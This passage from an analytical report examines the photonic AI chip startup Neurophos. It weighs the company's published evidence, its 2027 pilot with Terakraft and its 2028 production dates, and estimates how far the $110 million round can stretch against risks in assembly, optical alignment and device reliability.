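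But array size alone can't account for the energy gap. Even if all of Lightmatter's 1.2 picojoules per operation went into conversion, and an array eight times as wide cut that to an eighth, the result would be 150 femtojoules, about 50 times the OPU's projected figure. The rest of the reduction has to come from lower precision and better converters. Opticore's array also weakens the claim that silicon photonics can't scale. Each of its units takes up less than 0.0064 square millimeters, so 65,536 of them fit within a single exposure.

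Nicholas Harris, Lightmatter's chief executive, gave Cartlidge a different reason. He said the company realized it "would hit a wall" because it couldn't feed data to its processor quickly enough, so it developed an interconnect. Mark Wade of Ayar Labs, which chose interconnects from the start, also expected moving data between processors to be a bigger bottleneck than the processors themselves. Patel and Singh put the energy of one 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an on-chip arithmetic operation, and a bigger array makes the data-movement problem worse.

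Software was another obstacle because, as Liu and colleagues note, AI's programs, number formats and training methods all assume digital hardware. Q.ANT released its open-source development kit only in September 2026, almost two decades after Nvidia opened its GPUs to general programming. A photonic interconnect, by contrast, carries the same bits as a copper wire, so developers don't have to adapt their models to it.

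Digital chips also improved while the photonic companies were solving these problems. The processor Lightmatter described in 2025 was about as efficient as a GPU from 2020, and Nvidia had released two newer generations by then. The move to fewer bits per number helped GPUs as well as photonic chips.

Of these explanations, the difficulty of moving data best fits what the companies did next, because several of them chose to sell interconnects to address it. They also had a commercial reason to do so, since they could sell interconnects to GPU owners without first having to build a photonic processor that outperformed GPUs.

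Researchers can also become more optimistic about optical computing. In 2023 Ryan Hamerly told Cartlidge there were "good reasons to be skeptical" of it, because optical components would never be as dense as electronic ones. By 2026 he was presenting Opticore's processor.

### What Neurophos would have to publish

Hadia and colleagues left many computing metasurfaces out of their performance chart because the developers had not reported speed and energy for a whole system. They would require a fair comparison to use the same workload, accuracy target and method of counting operations, and to measure energy for the same parts of each machine. Morison and colleagues say the field has not agreed on which parts to include.

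For the OPU, that would mean publishing how much electricity the complete machine draws while running a named language model, with separate figures for the lasers, converters, memory and temperature control. The weights would have to change during the run, since Zhu and colleagues stress that a photonic system's energy use and speed depend on how often they do. Neurophos would also have to report the speed, the error in the totals, the model's accuracy and the share of the work done with light, all from that same run.

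Neurophos could run a 128 by 128 section of the metasurface with all 128 inputs active and compare the results directly with those from one of Lightmatter's cores. This first test wouldn't need a finished million-element chip.

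## From the funding round to a product

A successful test of that kind would show that the optics can multiply, but that is still far from a product. Data centers buy servers that come with software, spare parts and a delivery date. The table lists the stages between a single optical element and regular deliveries.

| Stage | Evidence that Neurophos has passed it | What the company has made public |
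|---|---|---|
| Working element | Measured range of amplitude and phase, switching speed, and consistency between elements | Says it has made and measured its modulators; no data |
| Working array | Matrix products with every row and column in use, and the error in the totals | Says it has completed a first demonstration; no data |
| Array with fast inputs and outputs | The same products at 56 gigahertz, through the chip's own modulators and converters, with the weights changing | Nothing |
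| Packaged module | Lasers, lenses, dies and memory that keep working together through months of heating and cooling | Plans |
| Server | A named language model running on several OPUs, with the power measured at the wall | Renderings and early sales |
| Customer trial | Results that the customer publishes from its own workloads | A pilot planned for 2027 |
| Volume production | Paid, repeated deliveries of working machines | Planned for 2028 |

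### From first silicon to a first array

*Neurophos bets on optical transistors to bend Moore's Law*, Briefly's summary of an article in The Register, says that in May Neurophos received its first silicon demonstrating the technique, made in a standard chip process. The summary doesn't give the year, but it must be 2025 because the article appeared around the time of the funding round.

That August, Terakraft and Neurophos (2025) announced a partnership and said that Neurophos had "fabricated, demonstrated, and characterized" its miniature modulators. In the same release, they based their claims about the performance of complete OPUs on "end-to-end simulation results" rather than measurements.

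Accounts from early 2026 are harder to reconcile. In the January release, Michael Stewart, managing partner of Microsoft's venture fund M12, referred to "a working proof of concept". TechSpot reported that Neurophos was still building a proof-of-concept chip, while TechRadar said engineers were already testing one. There were probably two chips, the one from 2025 that showed the elements working and a larger one to test the claims about density and power.

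SiliconANGLE also reported that Neurophos had reached more than 300 trillion operations per second per watt in early tests. The 675-watt OPU would need 348. The reported figure probably comes from a simulation or leaves out part of the system. A measurement of 300 on a system that included the converters would have been one of the best results in the field, and Neurophos would hardly have left it out of its press release.

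By August 2026, Neurophos had completed its "first compute demonstration with a metasurface array", according to a company profile on Deep Tech Week. The profile doesn't give the array's size, speed or accuracy, so the description could fit a 16 by 16 array with slow inputs as well as a full 1,024 by 1,024 array. Neurophos was also taping out (sending to the factory) more devices "with improved reliability and performance". That is normal at this stage, but it suggests the first array wasn't yet reliable or fast enough for a product.

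In the interview with Bowen, Harold likewise reports that the company has demonstrated key silicon for its optical core. He is also the press contact on the Terakraft release, so this isn't independent confirmation.

### Cloud companies and the Terakraft pilot

In January 2026, *Neurophos raises $110M for photonic chips based around metamaterial modulators* said potential customers could expect to start evaluating Neurophos's hardware that year. According to daily.dev, hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) would evaluate proof-of-concept chips in 2026. The August profile says that Neurophos is "engaged with the majority of hyperscalers" and is in commercial negotiations. "Engaged" could mean anything from a few meetings to tests in a customer's laboratory. None of these accounts gives test results or names a cloud company that has tested a chip.

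The only trial with a named host is in Norway, where Terakraft plans to host a pilot for selected business clients in 2027. The two companies call the pilot part of a commercial early access program. Flaherty notes in *Neurophos to test out optical AI chip in Norway* that the OPUs would work alongside GPUs. The release gives no number of chips, price or performance target, so it describes an agreement to run a trial rather than an order.

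Terakraft's site is a hydropower plant from 1919 that closed in 2008. Data Center Map's *Terakraft Sauda I* lists 10 megawatts as already available, but Oladimeji (2025) reported in *Vesper Infrastructure Acquires Terakraft* that this capacity would come after a refurbishment. Lake water cools the building, and Terakraft says cooling and other support use less than 10 percent as much power as the computers.

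Ten megawatts would be ample for a pilot, since it could run about 1,000 of the planned 10-kilowatt servers. The racks are more of a constraint, because each can take only up to 140 kilowatts, enough for 14 servers with 112 OPUs. In the rack Bowen envisions, the 256 Tulkas chips alone would draw 256 to 512 kilowatts, so the Norwegian site couldn't test it without a major upgrade.

Terakraft is also a small company. The business profile *TERAKRAFT AS* gives its 2024 operating income as 20.8 million Norwegian kroner, about $2 million, with a loss of 7.8 million kroner and no registered employees. The investment firm Vesper Infrastructure became its majority owner in August 2025, so it may have more money now. A small operator can risk trying experimental hardware more easily than a large one. But the trial would be useful to other buyers only if Terakraft or its clients published the machines'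 power use, speed and failure rate.

### The dates for 2027 and 2028

Published reports put Neurophos's first products in 2028 but differ on the details. SiliconANGLE says the company hopes to make its first complete systems by early 2028 and start production later that year. TechRadar and daily.dev give mid-2028 for production. TechSpot says the OPU won't ship before 2028 and that the first volumes will be in the thousands of chips. All of these dates come from the company, so their agreement doesn't make them more reliable.

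Under this schedule, the pilot would take place before Neurophos has built its first complete system. Either the pilot will use early, partly hand-built hardware, or one of the dates is wrong. Early hardware would be fine for testing whether the chip produces useful results, but it would be a weaker guide to the product's cost and reliability.

A new version of a chip typically takes at least eight months, including design changes, several months in the factory, packaging and testing. Starting from late August 2026, Neurophos has time for two successive new versions to fix any mistakes before production in mid-2028. A third would be ready in late August 2028 at the earliest.

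Neurophos took up to 15 months to get from first silicon to its first array demonstration. If the next stages each took 15 months, one after another, it would have an array with fast inputs and outputs in November 2027 and a packaged module in February 2029. The company now has far more people and can work on several stages at once, so it may well go faster, as it must to meet the 2028 date.

### The team

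Neurophos has used the money to hire quickly. In April, Neurophos (2026) announced that it had nearly tripled its headcount since the round and expected to double it again by the end of the year. On 10 September, Neurophos (2026) said that its workforce had quadrupled during the year and was on track to double again by year-end. The planned increase therefore rose from about six times the January headcount to about eight times. Neither release gives the number of employees.

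The September release also names Nathan Kundtz as chief technology officer. Hod Finkelstein held that post in January, and Innolope's copy of the March securities filing still lists him as an executive and Kundtz as a director. The release doesn't mention Finkelstein or explain the change. A new technology chief in the year of the first array demonstration could mean a change of design, or equally that the company wanted someone with more manufacturing experience.

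Kundtz founded Kymeta, which makes satellite antennas from metamaterials, and took it from a concept to products in use around the world, according to the release. He also has a physics doctorate from Duke and founded the metamaterials center at Intellectual Ventures, so he comes from the same circle as the founders and early investors.

Nigel Toon, who joined the board, co-founded Graphcore, a British maker of AI processors, and ran it until SoftBank bought it in 2024. Graphcore had working chips and its own software but couldn't take much business from Nvidia. That experience is relevant to Neurophos, whose customers would have to change both their chips and their software.

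Most of the other senior hires have backgrounds in the later stages of development. In April Neurophos hired a head of product engineering who had led work at Nvidia on co-packaged optics (optical connections built into the same package as a chip), and a head of quality and reliability from Intel. By September it had added two optics specialists and a director of board design. These hires are sensible for a company planning a product, but they are not evidence of how well the array works.

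The same release reports a new office in Sunnyvale, California, and a larger headquarters in Austin. (In January, the company planned to put a California engineering site in San Francisco; by April, the planned location was Redwood City.) Neurophos also planned to open a "low-rate initial production" facility in Austin before the end of 2026. Manufacturers use such sites to build small numbers of a product and fix problems in the production process before expanding it.

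### What $110 million can pay for

Staff are probably the largest expense. According to GeekWire, Neurophos had aimed for around 10 full-time employees within a year of its seed round, so 10 to 30 at the start of 2026 seems reasonable. An eightfold increase would bring that to between 80 and 240 by the end of the year. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office space, and headcount stays level in 2027, staff would cost $11 million to $33 million in 2026 and $24 million to $72 million in 2027.

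Chips are the next big expense. Before a factory can make a new design, it needs a set of masks, the patterned plates that print each layer. A set costs roughly $1 million to $2 million for a 28-nanometer process, which would suit the metasurface, and $10 million or more for the advanced processes that would suit the digital die. Early test chips cost much less because several customers can share a set.

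Designing a chip costs far more than making its masks. In 2018 the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated the full design cost, including software, at about $51 million for a 28-nanometer chip and $542 million for a 5-nanometer one. Startups often spend less, partly by designing simpler chips and licensing standard circuits.

Memory would also be a large expense. At an assumed $15 a gigabyte, the 768 gigabytes in one Tulkas T100 would cost about $11,500, or $11.5 million for the first thousand chips. Neurophos would have to pay most of that before its customers paid for the machines.

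The estimates below cover January 2026 to mid-2028. Neurophos hasn't published its budget, so they are round assumptions.

| Expense | Low estimate, $ million | High estimate, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 47 | 141 |
| Test chips | 5 | 15 |
| Masks for the production dies, with one correction | 20 | 60 |
| Licensed circuits and design software | 20 | 50 |
| Packaging, optics and test equipment | 15 | 40 |
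| Parts for the first 1,000 OPUs | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 127 | 336 |

In the low case, the $110 million would last through the pilot and run out as production began. In the high case, it would run out during 2027. Neurophos will very likely need more money from investors, customer deposits or loans before it has much revenue. This is normal for a Series A company, but it means the 2028 date also depends on future funding.

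Other companies' spending supports the same conclusion. Lightelligence had raised more than $100 million and had about 150 employees when it demonstrated its 64 by 64 proof of concept, according to Wheeler. Graphcore raised about $700 million in all.

Neurophos's $110 million round is large for a photonic processor company. Q.ANT's Series A raised €62 million ($71.8 million), according to All About Circuits. Opticore, whose measured array comes closest to Neurophos's plans, changed its name to Ceres and raised $65 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *Ceres emerges from stealth with $65m* (8 December 2026).

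Makers of digital AI chips have raised much more. In 2025 d-Matrix announced a $275 million round, Groq a $750 million round and Cerebras a $1.1 billion round. All three already had working chips and didn't have to develop a new kind of optical device first.

Neurophos may find it easy to raise more money, but poor results from a working array could make that much harder. According to the Deep Tech Week profile, the Series A was three times oversubscribed, which would mean offers of about $330 million if the multiple refers to the final amount. Investors made those offers before they could see a working array, and they will expect results from one by the next round.

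### What the investors' support shows

The investors gave their reasons in the January release, which Silicon Catalyst published in full. Stewart of M12 said that demand for AI was testing the supply of computing and electricity, and that new approaches may make possible the growth in computing systems "that will be needed before the end of the decade". He said the plan had a timeline "we can underwrite and believe in". Chris Alliegro of MetaVC, the earliest backer, said his fund had believed from the start that physics would limit AI. Jonathan Goldberg of Carbon Direct Capital stressed lower emissions from chips.

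These are mostly reasons to want a chip like the OPU. Only Stewart's comment about the timeline concerns whether Neurophos can build it. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, gave SiliconANGLE a more general explanation, that investors expect enormous demand for AI computing and don't think Nvidia can meet it alone.

Professional investors normally see confidential test data and ask outside experts to check it, so their support is some evidence that the basic device works and that the plan has no obvious flaw. But a fund could reasonably invest in Neurophos while thinking the company would probably fail. If it saw a 10 percent chance of getting back 30 times its money and a 90 percent chance of losing it all, it would expect to triple its investment on average.

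Microsoft's involvement goes a little further than its fund's investment. Marc Tremblay, a senior engineer responsible for the company's AI infrastructure, said in the release that the industry needs "a breakthrough in compute" and that Neurophos is developing one. SiliconANGLE describes Microsoft as exploring the chip's benefits, and the August profile says Microsoft "engaged deeply" before investing. This suggests that people who choose Microsoft's hardware have looked at the design.

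None of this is an order. M12 buys shares hoping they will rise in value, while Microsoft's data center teams need machines that work by a certain date. An order would specify a quantity, a price and a delivery schedule, and usually tests the machines must pass before Microsoft pays. The release mentions no such order. Even a small paid order from Microsoft, with published test conditions, would be stronger evidence than a larger investment by M12.

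### Where the schedule could slip

Yield, the share of manufactured units that work, may be less of a problem for the optical core than its million elements suggest. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a fair figure for a mature process, about 98 percent of 25-square-millimeter cores would have no random defect, compared with 42 percent of the largest dies a lithography machine can print. GPU makers salvage many flawed dies by switching off the faulty cores, but the OPU would have only one optical core. It could still work with a few bad elements, since one wrong product among 1,024 changes a typical total by about 3 percent. A broken line that disabled a whole row or column would be much worse.

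Assembly is a greater risk. If it took ten steps and each succeeded 97 percent of the time, only 74 percent of modules would work. A late failure could also waste good dies and thousands of dollars' worth of memory.

The optics make assembly harder. With elements 5 microns apart, a sideways shift of 1 micron would put about a fifth of the light on the wrong element. An error of 0.1 percent in the lens's magnification would move the image at the edge of the array by 2.5 microns. If the metasurface and photonic dies sat 10 millimeters apart, warming by 50 degrees Celsius would push them about 8.5 microns further apart on an ordinary plastic-based package, or 1.3 microns on a silicon base. The optics would have to tolerate or correct even the smaller shift. Engineers can align each module by adjusting the lens while the light is on, but this is slow. The Austin production site may be intended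 for this kind of work.

Proving reliability takes time, however many engineers the company hires. To handle long prompts, the OPU's elements would need to switch at 10 megahertz. At that speed, each element would change state about 1.6 × 10^15 times in five years. A standard 1,000-hour test would cover roughly 2 percent of that. Engineers speed up such tests with higher temperatures and voltages, but they first have to learn how a new device wears out. If a test revealed a weakness in the metasurface, Neurophos would have to change the design, make new chips and repeat the test.

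Access to factories could also cause delays. According to Tom's Hardware, Bowen says the optical elements use existing manufacturing technology, so companies such as Intel or TSMC could make them. The August profile says Neurophos is working with leading foundries and packaging companies but doesn't name them. With a standard process, Neurophos doesn't need to build its own factory, but it still has to get the silicon photonics from a specialist line and reserve high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which Nvidia buys in far larger quantities. With a first run of only thousands of chips, Neurophos would have little bargaining power if supplies were short.
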